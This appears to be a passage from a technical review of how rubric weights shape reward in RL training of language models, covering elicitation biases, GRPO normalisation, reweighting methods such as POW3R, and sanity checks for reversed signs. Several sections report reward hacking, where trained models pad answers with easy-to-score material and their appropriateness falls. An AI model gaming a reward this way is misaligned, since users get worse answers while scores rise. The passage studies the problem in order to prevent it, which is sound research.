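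One such error is the neglect of range mentioned earlier. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), the standard reference on this error, reports that when an attribute's range changed, people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was greater when people stated ratios directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

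*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results of eight such studies. Some use an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights fully and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34, with values between 0.17 and 0.75.

The index varies widely with the method used to elicit weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports experiments in which it was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they used swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they stated how much of one attribute would offset another. In the earlier example about length, widening the range from 200 words to 900 should have raised the weight from 2 points to 9. If we read the index loosely as the share of the adjustment that people make, an author rating importance directly would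 raise the weight to only 2.8 points, and one using swing weighting would raise it to 6.3.

Experts who choose labels such as "critical" and "nice to have" are rating importance directly, the method with the lowest index. The labels' descriptions may help a little. To apply PRBench's top label, an expert has to imagine a response that doesn't meet the criterion and judge whether it would fail to address the prompt.

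People sometimes adjust their weights to the range of values an attribute can take. In a 1990 experiment that Monat describes, graduate students choosing apartments changed their weights when rents varied more widely. In another set of six experiments, five found no sensitivity to range. The sixth, which did find it, used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, so participants had no experience of the scales and had to use the ranges they were given. A rubric author usually has experience of the subject, so may weight "correctness" in general instead of the particular failures that a criterion covers.

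Monat uses a choice of car to show how much damage this can do. The buyer gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, so price barely distinguishes them. But if the analyst stretches each attribute to run from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, the cheapest car wins by 7.0 to 3.0 over the dearest, which is better in every other respect. (Monat's text gives the dearest car 0.3, but the scores and weights in his own table come to 3.0.)

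Full adjustment would cut the weight of price to 18% and reverse the result. With an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, the weight falls only to 51%, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their importance weights, and should instead fix the ends of each scale using the best and worst outcomes the person can imagine, so the person can keep a stable weight. This approach suits met-or-not-met criteria better than it suits the group-by-group stretching of Yu and colleagues, because the wording of a met-or-not-met criterion fixes both levels.

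### The pull towards equal weights

People tend to give different attributes similar weights, a habit known as *equalising bias*. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five weighting methods on 146 university students choosing a form of public transport.

Point allocation, SMART and swing weighting all produced more equalising bias than the analytic hierarchy process or the best-worst method. In point allocation, people divide a fixed total among the attributes. In SMART, they give the least important attribute 10 points and score the others upwards from there. In swing weighting, they start by giving the most important attribute 100 points. The analytic hierarchy process has people compare attributes in pairs. In the best-worst method, they compare every attribute with the most important one, then with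 the least important.

Most rubric projects use something close to a rating, in which the author gives each criterion a number and the total isn't fixed. Point allocation makes the trade-off visible, since an author who adds a point for headings has to take it from another criterion. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that a fixed total alone would stop authors from spreading the points too evenly.

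Grouping the attributes into a hierarchy reduced the bias with all five methods. This somewhat supports weighting categories before criteria, although how an author splits up the categories also affects the weights, as described in the previous section.

*MoReBench* gives 2 or 3 points to 86% of its positive criteria. This bias would produce such weights, but the weights don't prove it, because philosophers may have left out the criteria that deserved only 1 point.

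### The starting number matters

SMART starts from the least important attribute and swing weighting from the most important, so comparing them is a good test of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) had 146 students in Tehran weight the cost, time, environmental effect and comfort of four ways to cross the city. Each student used every method, in random order. The table gives the average weights for the 108 students whose most and least important attributes were the same under both methods.

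| Attribute, by importance | Starting from 10 (SMART) | Starting from 100 (swing) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.420 | 0.362 |
| Second | 0.306 | 0.283 |
| Third | 0.207 | 0.228 |
| Least important | 0.068 | 0.128 |

(The paper's text has the two figures in the last row the wrong way round, as its own table of differences makes clear.)

The top attribute thus weighed about 6.2 times as much as the bottom one when students worked upwards, but only 2.8 times as much when they worked downwards. If these ratios applied to the dosing rubric, with the dose at 5 points, each style criterion would be worth 0.8 points working upwards and 1.8 working downwards. At 1.8 points each, the three style criteria together would outweigh the dose, though the author's priorities were the same.

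Neither set of weights is known to be right, because preferences have no known correct values to compare them with. Rezaei avoided this problem in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* by having students estimate quantities with known values. Both methods gave too much weight to small quantities and too little to large ones. If the same is true of importance, swing weighting, the method recommended earlier for a single rubric, makes the weights more equal than the rubric's author intends. This possible drawback is a reason to check its results against whole responses.

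Rezaei and colleagues propose the best-worst method as a remedy, because it has an anchor at each end. It gave more weight to the major attributes, and less to the minor ones, than either alternative did. This is encouraging, but Rezaei invented the method, and more widely spread weights aren't necessarily more accurate.

Asking about trade-offs can also bias the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weight three features of an apartment by saying how much of one would make up for a loss in another. The weights depended significantly on whether the questions used the most or the least important feature as the reference. Using both as references reduced the bias. For the dosing rubric, this would mean asking how much each criterion is worth compared with avoiding hallucination, then compared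 with headings, and looking into any large discrepancy between the answers.

### Experts write different rubrics for the same task

It is hard to say whether a correlation of +0.195 is poor without knowing how closely experts agree with one another, because two very noisy sets of weights can't correlate strongly. For example, suppose repeated weightings by human authors correlated at only 0.5 with each other, and repeated votes by the panel did too. The correlation between weights and votes would then average at most about 0.5, even if both groups had the same underlying priorities.

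*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives an idea of how much people who write rubrics differ. For each business case, annotators with the same reference solution independently wrote rubrics and used them to grade answers. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. Only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

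Agreement between people and a model was slightly lower. A human score and one from an automatically written rubric were within ten points in 40% of cases. The annotators still judged all of these rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, and rated 96% of them as either closely aligned with their own or different but valid.

These figures combine differences in criteria, weights and verdicts. Two graders might choose the same criteria but disagree about their importance, or agree about importance but disagree about whether the answer meets them. To measure disagreement about weights alone, several specialists would have to weight the same list of criteria independently. Five pharmacists could do this for the dosing rubric in an afternoon, and the correlations between their weights would provide the human baseline that the persona panel lacks.

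## What the weights do during training

A badly chosen weight harms a model only if it changes the training update. GRPO uses rubric scores only to compare rollouts for the same prompt, so part of what the rubric author wrote doesn't affect training.

### What GRPO keeps of a written ratio

Suppose a rollout's score is the weighted sum of its verdicts divided by a constant C, as in formula (a) without clipping. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if rollout i meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let pⱼ be the share of the group that meets it. Subtracting the group's mean score leaves:

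rᵢ - mean = [w₁(sᵢ₁ - p₁) + w₂(sᵢ₂ - p₂) + … + wₖ(sᵢₖ - pₖ)] ÷ C

The standard deviation of the scores contains the same factor 1/C, so the two cancel when GRPO divides:

advantage of rollout i = [w₁(sᵢ₁ - p₁) + … + wₖ(sᵢₖ - pₖ)] ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the raw weighted sums. The rubric's point total no longer appears. A criterion on which all the rollouts get the same verdict contributes nothing, because s then equals p for every rollout and the term is zero at any weight.

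If only one criterion varies within a group, its weight cancels too, because the numerator is w(s - p) and σ is |w|√(p(1 - p)). Only the sign of w remains. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts hallucinate and all 8 score the same on every other criterion. The six faithful rollouts get an advantage of +0.58 and the two hallucinating ones get -1.73, whether the penalty is 1 point or 10. If the author got the sign wrong, the hallucinating rollouts would get +1.73, so in such a group a reversed criterion does as much damage at 1 point as at 10.

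Weights matter when criteria conflict within a group. Suppose headings earn 2 points and half of the eight rollouts use them, including one of the two that hallucinate. The table shows the advantages under three penalties for hallucination.

| Rollout | Number | Penalty 2 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, nothing invented | 3 | +1.13 | +0.79 | +0.69 |
| No headings, nothing invented | 3 | -0.38 | +0.34 | +0.46 |
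| Headings, invented claim | 1 | -0.38 | -1.46 | -1.61 |
| No headings, invented claim | 1 | -1.89 | -1.91 | -1.84 |

At a penalty of 2, a plain rollout without invented claims ties with a well-presented one that contains them, and at 10 it scores far higher. Doubling the penalty to 20 barely strengthens the push against hallucination. The difference in advantage due to an invented claim grows only from 2.25 to 2.29, while the difference due to headings falls from 0.45 to 0.23. GRPO preserves the new ratio of 10 to 1, but almost entirely by weakening the push towards headings.

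The division also gives small margins the same effect as large ones. Suppose four rollouts in a group give the correct dose and the contraindication in dense prose (9 points), and the other four are well presented but give the children's dose (10 points). The wrong-dose rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get -1, as they would if the margin were 10 points. If each style criterion is cut to 1 point, the correct rollouts still total 9 but the wrong-dose ones fall to 7, and the advantages swap. A small change to the weights can therefore reverse the update for one prompt and leave the update for another unchanged.

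### Variants that keep more or less of the size

Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a weight still affects the size of the advantages. With 2 of 8 rollouts hallucinating, formula (a) at a penalty of 10 gives advantages of -0.50 to those two and +0.17 to the rest. At a penalty of 1, the advantages are -0.05 and +0.02. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 doubles the push against hallucination without changing the push on headings, which is probably what most rubric writers expect.

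The choice of scoring formula matters more in these variants. Under formula (b), doubling the penalty also raises the denominator from 25 to 35, so the push against hallucination grows by only 43% and the push towards headings shrinks by 29%. Prompts whose rollouts differ on heavily weighted criteria also get a larger share of the update than they would with the division.

Other methods discard more information about the size of the margin between rollouts. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the rollouts in a group two at a time and converts each weighted margin into points. A narrow win earns 1 point and a win by more than a set threshold earns 2. Changing a weight therefore affects the reward only if it changes a winner or moves a margin across the threshold.

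### Effective weight

A criterion's *effective weight* is its influence on the training update, as distinct from the number the author wrote. A simple measure multiplies the absolute weight by the standard deviation of the verdicts within the group:

effective weight = |w| × √(p(1 - p))

This ignores correlations between criteria, but it shows how much the criteria's relative influence in training can differ from their written weights. Suppose eight rollouts for the dosing prompt get these verdicts.

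| Criterion | Weight | Rollouts that meet it | Scoring mass | Share of effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct dose | +5 | 8 | 20% | 0% |
| B, contraindication | +4 | 0 | 16% | 0% |
| S1, headings | +2 | 4 | 8% | 16% |
| S2, plain language | +2 | 4 | 8% | 16% |
| S3, under 200 words | +2 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| H, unsupported fact | -10 | 1 | 40% | 54% |

The rubric gives correctness more points than style, but on this prompt correctness has no influence on the update. This doesn't matter for the dose, which the model already gets right, but it does for the contraindication. No rollout names the contraindication, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and raising its weight from 4 to 400 would have no effect.

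Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often all the rollouts in a group get the same verdict on a criterion. They sampled groups of rollouts from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from their own collection of questions about images. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every rollout in a group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. About half of the highest-weighted criteria had no variation, and the human weights were essentially uncorrelated with the variation in verdicts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found even more agreement, with unanimous verdicts on 52% to 81% of criteria, depending on the model and dataset.

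One response is to choose prompts from which the model can still learn. Before training, Yu and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt and kept only prompts on which at least one rollout got no credit for an essential criterion. In one dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 prompts. The filter removes prompts that the model has already mastered but keeps those on which every rollout fails.

### POW3R: more weight where rollouts disagree

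Tyagi and colleagues' own remedy is to adjust the weights during training. Their method, POW3R (Policy-Aware Rubric Reward), first gives each category of criteria an equal share of the score, then multiplies each criterion's human weight by a factor that starts at 1. After each pass through the data, it updates the factors in four steps:

1. It calculates the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts and divides it by the weighted average for the category.
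2. It averages the result with 1, so that the human weight keeps some influence.
3. It limits this target to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. It moves the old factor a fifth of the way towards the target.

In the dosing rubric, suppose that all eight rollouts give the dose and half name the contraindication. The target is 0.67 for the dose and 1.5 for the contraindication. After one pass, the dose's weight falls from 5 to 4.67 and the contraindication's rises from 4 to 4.40. After a second pass with the same verdicts, the weights are 4.41 and 4.72, so the contraindication now has the larger weight.

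Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on each of two datasets, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and averaged three runs for each result. The table gives scores on held-out prompts. Scores for the image questions use the original human weights, regardless of which weights the model was trained on.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Plain weighted sum | Equal category shares | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
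| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Images, Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R came first every time, beating the plain sum by 2.2 points on average. The equal category shares accounted for 1.0 point of that lead and the changing factors for the other 1.2. An all-or-nothing reward left every model within 0.2 points of its untrained score, presumably because few rollouts passed every criterion, so in most groups all the rollouts got the same reward.

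POW3R also sped up learning. On the image questions, Qwen3-VL-4B reached a validation score of 46 by step 83 with POW3R and by step 249 with the plain sum. Validation ran only about every 83 steps, so the threefold speed-up is a rough figure.

The POW3R paper's explanation for the gains is less convincing. It reports that static weights put 45% to 51% of within-category weight on criteria that can't affect training, and that POW3R widens the spread of rewards by 25% to 37%. By the derivation above, though, weight on a unanimous criterion isn't wasted in a plain sum, because the criterion cancels and the division rescales the rest. The division also removes any uniform widening of the spread. POW3R can break a tie between rollouts with different verdicts, but it can't separate rollouts whose verdicts all agree. In other groups, its effect has to come from changing the ratios among the criteria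 that vary, both within and between categories.

### Rubric Response Theory: quality instead of points

Yazdani and colleagues drop the author's points from the reward altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty. Each rollout has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

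probability that a rollout meets the criterion = Φ(a(z - b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A criterion with high discrimination sharply separates good rollouts from poor ones. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits a rollout's whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior that most qualities lie near zero.

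Two rollouts with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. Missing an easy criterion is strong evidence against a rollout that otherwise looks good, and meeting a hard one is strong evidence for a rollout that otherwise looks poor. Criteria that all rollouts meet or all rollouts miss can also affect the gaps between rewards, which they never do in a weighted sum.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with 8 rollouts per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the results averaged over the datasets. The last column uses the authors' points, which Rubric Response Theory had not used in its reward.

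| Training reward | Criteria met | Share of authors' points |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of points | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Rubric Response Theory | 75.1% | 75.5% |

The method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over the weighted sum on medicine and science criteria that the untrained model often failed. It also helps choose which criteria to judge. With only half of the criteria judged, it stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all of them judged.

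The advantage did not carry over to other models. Compared with the weighted sum, the share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had a single training run, so even the 1.7-point gain on the main model could owe a good deal to luck. The gain for POW3R is a partial replication by a different group, but it also comes from one run. DIVA, another method that weights criteria by how much their scores vary, ended 0.7 points below the weighted sum on the authors' points.

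### Whether reweighting respects the author's priorities

A statement of importance is about the finished answer, and a training weight is only a means of producing that answer. Judged by the finished answers, the results favour reweighting. POW3R and Rubric Response Theory both raised scores calculated with the original points. POW3R also raised the share of image questions on which a response met every required criterion, by about 2 percentage points over the plain sum.

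But the averages don't show much about the trade-offs within any one rubric. POW3R lets the ratio between the weights of two criteria in the same category change by a factor of at most 2.2. A criterion worth 5 points can therefore fall below one worth 4, as the dose did, but not below one worth 2. This is dangerous if the model later starts getting the dose wrong, because the factors need several passes to recover and the contraindication would still carry more weight in the meantime.

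Giving each category an equal share departs further from the rubric author's wishes. If the dosing rubric had separate categories for correctness, style and hallucination, each would get a third of the score. A correct but plain response would tie with a well-presented one that contained no medical facts. POW3R keeps the human weights only as a starting point within each category, although Tyagi and colleagues describe it as preserving them.

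*Focal Reward* can change the ratios much more. It estimates how fully the best rollouts satisfy each criterion, as a number P from 0 to 1, and multiplies the written weight by (1 - P)², apart from a small constant. At 90% satisfaction a criterion keeps 1% of its weight, and at 50% it keeps 25%. If the dose were at 90% and headings at 50%, headings would count ten times as much as the dose. Huang and colleagues still report average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights on three models, so the shift may help while the model reliably satisfies an easy criterion.

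Rubric Response Theory does not guarantee any particular ratio between criteria. Suppose the three style criteria are easy (b = -1) and the dose criterion is hard (b = 1), all with a discrimination of 1, and the prior on quality has a variance of 1. A response with all three style features but no correct dose gets an estimated quality of 0.24. One with the correct dose but no headings gets 0.17, although it would win 9 to 6 on the author's points. A discrimination of 2 for the dose criterion would reverse the result, but the network learns discrimination from verdicts, and the author can't set it.

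Yazdani and colleagues restrict their method to rubrics in which every criterion becomes more likely to be met as a single underlying quality rises. The dosing rubric may not qualify, since a more complete leaflet is less likely to stay under 200 words. When criteria conflict, the author's exchange rate between them matters most, so a method that replaces it should be tested on those cases. This reweighting also doesn't correct a wrong sign. If some rollouts meet a reversed criterion and others don't, POW3R may increase its weight.

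### Why training favours cheap criteria

Effective weight also sharpens the earlier argument from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that weighted sums encourage models to collect easy points. The expected reward is:

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Here p is the model's probability of meeting a criterion, so each percentage point increase in p adds reward in proportion to that criterion's share of the weight. The researchers make this argument about the objective and don't claim to prove what an optimiser will do.

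GRPO further increases the influence of the easy criteria. Suppose a model makes the right triage decision in 2% of its responses and reminds the patient to drink water in half of them. In 85% of groups of eight, no response gets the triage right, so that criterion contributes nothing at any weight. In almost every group, some responses include the reminder and others don't. This might be why tripling the weights of critical criteria didn't help in the study's earlier experiment, though testing the idea would require each group's verdicts on those criteria.

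The main weighted-sum results for the edited answers to 300 clinical cases appeared earlier, but the study also tested other ways of scoring those answers. The table shows the change in reward, in points out of 100. The middle column puts the same criteria into groups, and a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. The last column adds one criterion to the ordinary weighted sum, which requires the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

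| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | Weighted sum plus scope criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +3.0 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Name only the topic | -0.4 | +0.6 | -1.6 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -4.6 |
| Delete the key recommendation | -0.9 | -0.8 | -0.5 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.7 |

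Under the weighted sum, including a dangerous test doesn't lower the score because no criterion forbids it. Grouping removes the reward for naming an item but doesn't increase the reward for the key recommendation. The result in that row may be partly due to the judge, since Fan and Yoon found that judges often still give credit for content after it has been deleted.

Training produced the behaviour that the test predicts. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The model's score on the ordinary HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell by more than half. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the fall.

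The argument is weaker outside medicine. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, compared with 37 in medicine, yet training lowered appropriateness by 11 points on a general set of criteria. The researchers attribute this drop to a second incentive, the points that relevant but unrequested material earns in every domain. Such material earned nearly as many points in writing as in medicine, but appropriateness in writing rose by 16 points, which the researchers do not explain.

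The scope criterion shows that a weight can make a difference within an ordinary sum. The researchers gave it between a sixth and a third of the total weight, and appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, about the same gain as from grouping. The untrained model failed the criterion 54% of the time, so its scores varied plenty in addition to having a large written weight. The gain was partly to be expected, because the criterion rewards nearly what the physicians' criteria check. The training judge was also unreliable on this criterion. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the failures on the untrained model's answers and judged 52% of them unwarranted.

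### Whether better weights produce better models

The strongest evidence that setting weights may not be worth the effort comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 37.2% when the rubrics included importance labels and 38.8% when they didn't. Using only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their labels.

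The 1.6-point difference is too small to show that labels do harm. The researchers give no measure of variation between runs, and elsewhere in the same paper they report 35.9% for what appears to be the same model, prompts and rubric generator. What the comparison shows also depends on how the judge combined the criteria. If it gave one overall rating, it could still give a correct diagnosis more weight than a tidy layout, even without the labels.

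*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides stronger support for having the judge combine the criteria into an overall rating, which was its best method overall. On a model with 8 billion parameters, training on this rating gave an appropriateness of 47.6, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. On the smaller model, it also raised the ordinary HealthBench score from 32.1 to 34.9. Reweighting the criteria within the sum left the smaller model's appropriateness almost unchanged.

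When rubric weights stay fixed during training, a language model's initial weights seem to add little over uniform ones. Huang and colleagues compared the two, using weights from GPT-4o and averaging results across six benchmarks.

| Model | Uniform weights | GPT-4o's weights | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5 | 66.4 | 61.4 |

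The difference between the two sets of weights is always less than one point. The veto did clearly worse than either, which is a reason not to replace weights with gates across a whole dataset. Shen and colleagues found a similar result for assigned weights, which scored slightly below uniform ones on both of their models.

More carefully made weights have done better. Yang and colleagues' weights from pairwise comparisons gained 2.7 to 4.5 points over uniform weights on one benchmark. So weights can matter, but the average benefit is modest and depends on how they were made. Judging by the derivation, one reason for the modest benefit may be that GRPO discards much of the difference between two sets of weights that rank the rollouts alike.

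Comparing sensible weights with each other reveals little about how much damage bad ones do. A more direct test would be to train one model on the original dosing rubric, a second with the sizes of the weights shuffled, and a third with the sign of H reversed. Shuffling would do the most harm on prompts where the more correct rollouts have worse style. Reversing the sign should be worse, because whenever rollouts differ only on H, GRPO rewards the invented claim at full strength, even if the rubric's author gave H only one point.

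## How rubric pipelines check weights and signs

Rubric authors therefore have good reason to look for wrong signs before training. Most of the checks described here need only a few test responses and some arithmetic. In published pipelines, however, more effort has gone into reviewing the wording of criteria and the accuracy of judges than into testing the weights and their signs.

### What four pipelines report

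PRBench has the most thorough review of the four. After one expert writes a rubric, a second expert reviews and edits it and sends the author feedback. A program then checks the criteria against design rules, such as testing only one thing per criterion, and reviewers read a random sample by hand. Finally, an independent expert marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gives a short written reason. Akyürek and colleagues report that these experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

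That percentage doesn't cover the weights. The experts judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and Akyürek and colleagues don't mention points when they describe this work. The second expert may have corrected some weights while editing, but the paper doesn't report it.

HealthBench is useful for checking rubrics. Researchers can test a judge against physicians' verdicts on whether responses meet the benchmark's consensus criteria, though these verdicts don't cover how many points to assign. According to Gunjal and colleagues, 4,203 of its 5,000 conversations also include an ideal answer vetted by clinicians.

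*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) tests whole rubrics on pairs of responses. Its rubrics consist of "hard rules", taken from explicit requirements in the prompt, and "principles", which describe more general qualities. Neither kind has a numeric weight.

| Pipeline | Criterion text reviewed | Weights reviewed | Signs tested | Scores tested on ranked responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues) | By a second expert and an independent one | Not reported | A wording rule, but no reported test | Not reported |
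| Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 3,027 pairs, with overall ratings instead of weighted sums |
| OpenRubrics (Liu and colleagues) | Only through the test on pairs | No numeric weights | No signs | Pairs, with a model reading the rubric |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Rubrics taken from RubricHub | Weights taken from RubricHub | All weights positive | Trained and untrained models, compared by judges without a rubric |

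Projects that derive weights from data, such as those of Mu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, test the weights on ranked responses in the process of obtaining them. Authors who write the weights themselves need to test them separately.

### What a second reader can find

Suppose the dosing rubric has two faults. Someone has reworded H as "states no fact the source does not support" but left its weight at -10. The style criteria are still worth 2 points each, so together they outweigh the dose criterion.

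A second expert who reads the criteria would notice a wrong dose, a vague phrase or a duplicate. But the faults in the new wording of H and in "uses headings" aren't visible in the text of any single criterion. Both criteria are clear, accurate and relevant, so an expert in PRBench's validation study would probably agree with them.

In the finance rubric described earlier, two criteria labelled "Important" are worth 8 and 9 points, which suggests that a careful review can miss errors in the numbers. A program that compared each label with its permitted range would find both errors.

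A reviewer could also check whether each criterion has the right sign and number of points. The reviewer needs to see the whole rubric for this, because 2 points for headings looks harmless until someone adds up the style criteria. The check would be even more informative if the reviewer set the weights without seeing the author's, and the two then discussed the largest differences.

### Scoring an ideal, an empty and a damaged answer

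The author can also score responses whose quality they already know. The table gives the totals for five test responses under the original and reversed wordings of H.

| Test response | Total, H as intended | Total, H reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 15 | 5 |
| Empty | 2 | -8 |
| Ideal, plus an invented claim | 5 | 15 |
| Ideal, but with the children's dose | 10 | 0 |
| Correct dose and contraindication, but long, dense and without headings | 9 | -1 |

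An ideal answer should score 1 under formula (a) or (b). With H reversed, it scores 0.33 under (a) and 0.60 under (b). Scoring an ideal answer exposes every kind of reversed criterion, because the answer either incurs a penalty it doesn't deserve or misses points that only a faulty answer can earn. This check can't detect weights that are out of proportion, since an ideal answer scores 1 whether the dose is worth 5 points or 500.

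The same check would reveal the conflict over pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' medical sample. Under their training weights, the seven criteria for the acidosis question total 5.3 points. An ideal answer meets the six positive criteria and avoids the error described in the pitfall. If the judge reads the printed wording literally, that answer doesn't get the pitfall's 0.9 points, so it earns 4.4 points, a score of 0.83.

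Judge errors also cause false alarms. If a judge gets 92% of criteria right and its errors are independent, it gets all six verdicts on the dosing rubric right only 61% of the time. So before changing anything, an author should check which criterion lost the points and read the judge's explanation.

Comparing the ideal answer with an empty one doesn't reveal either fault. Neither answer invents anything, so reversing H lowers both totals by 10 and leaves the gap at 13 points. The comparison can reveal a rubric that rewards empty answers, such as one that consists mainly of criteria about things to avoid and adds a large bonus for brevity.

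To make a damaged answer, the author introduces one error into the ideal answer, then checks that the score falls. When H is reversed, adding an invented claim raises the total from 5 to 15, which exposes the fault. Replacing the dose with the children's dose still lowers the total from 5 to 0, as it should, so that test would miss the fault. Each penalty therefore needs a test answer that contains the error it penalizes.

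The test with edited clinical answers in the previous section takes this check further, because the researchers measured how much each edit changed the score and not only whether the score fell.

### Testing pairs whose order is known

Gunjal and colleagues built the largest set of damaged answers among these pipelines. They gave the language model o3 ideal answers from HealthBench and asked it for a worse but still plausible version of each. The model explained its plan, wrote the new answer, and then listed the text it had added and removed. The damage could affect accuracy, completeness, clarity, safety, specificity, structure or tone. People then screened the new answers and kept only those that were objectively worse, which left 3,027 pairs of ideal and worse answers.

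Judges of several sizes rated each answer from 1 to 10, with or without the rubric. The rubric helped every judge prefer the better answer more often, and it helped the smaller judges most. Rubrics written with access to a reference answer worked better than those written without one.

These results support the content of the rubrics but not their weights, because the judges gave overall ratings and the experiment never calculated a weighted sum. The researchers could have used their training weights to score the same pairs with the same rubrics.

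Even then, many of the pairs wouldn't test the proportions between the weights. If the worse answer meets only some of the criteria that the better one meets, and no others, any set of positive weights gives the better answer the higher score. Most pairs made by deleting material are of this kind. They can reveal a wrong sign on a requirement or an unreliable judge, but not that headings have too much weight.

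A pair of answers can test the proportions between weights only if each answer is better than the other at something. The last two rows of the table above form such a pair. The answer with the children's dose beats the correct but plain one by 10 to 9, which shows the style problem. It still wins when H's sign is reversed, by 0 to -1, because neither answer invents anything, so this pair can't be used to detect the reversed sign.

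Liu and colleagues use preference pairs to filter rubrics automatically. They give a language model a prompt and a set of responses ranked by preference, and the model writes a rubric to explain the ranking. The same model then uses the rubric to judge each pair of responses. If it gets at least half of the pairs right, they keep the rubric in the dataset, but only for the pairs the model judged correctly.

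This filter removes rubrics that clearly rank responses in the wrong order, but its threshold is low. When there are only two responses, a model guessing at random would pass half the time. The four dosing rollouts make six pairs. With H reversed, the weighted sum misorders the three pairs that include the breakfast rollout and orders the other three correctly. A filter that applied the same threshold to weighted sums would accept the rubric, then discard the three misordered pairs, from which the author could have noticed the error.

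The model may also choose the better response by judging overall quality and ignoring a bad criterion. People don't always rank the responses, either. Liu and colleagues used two reward models to rank the answers in their science and medical data. Their final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 70.1 across its benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for the same base model writing and applying rubrics without fine-tuning. That gain also reflects better rubric generation and training, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

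### Three checks from autonomous driving

Engineers who write rewards for robots and vehicles have struggled with similar problems for longer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications. On each of the first three checks, most or all of the reward functions failed.

The first check is whether a reward encourages a particular way of behaving instead of measuring the desired outcome. The researchers were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used such rewards. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. The criterion "Uses headings" carries a similar risk, because the author presumably wants patients to find the dose quickly, and headings may not help in a three-sentence answer.

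The second check concerns preference orderings. If people agree that one drive is better than another, the reward function should score it higher. The trade-off pair in the dosing example applies the same test to written responses.

The third check uses *indifference points*, which show how much risk a reward function tolerates. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns -50. Let p be the probability of a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when:

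10(1 - p) - 50p = 0

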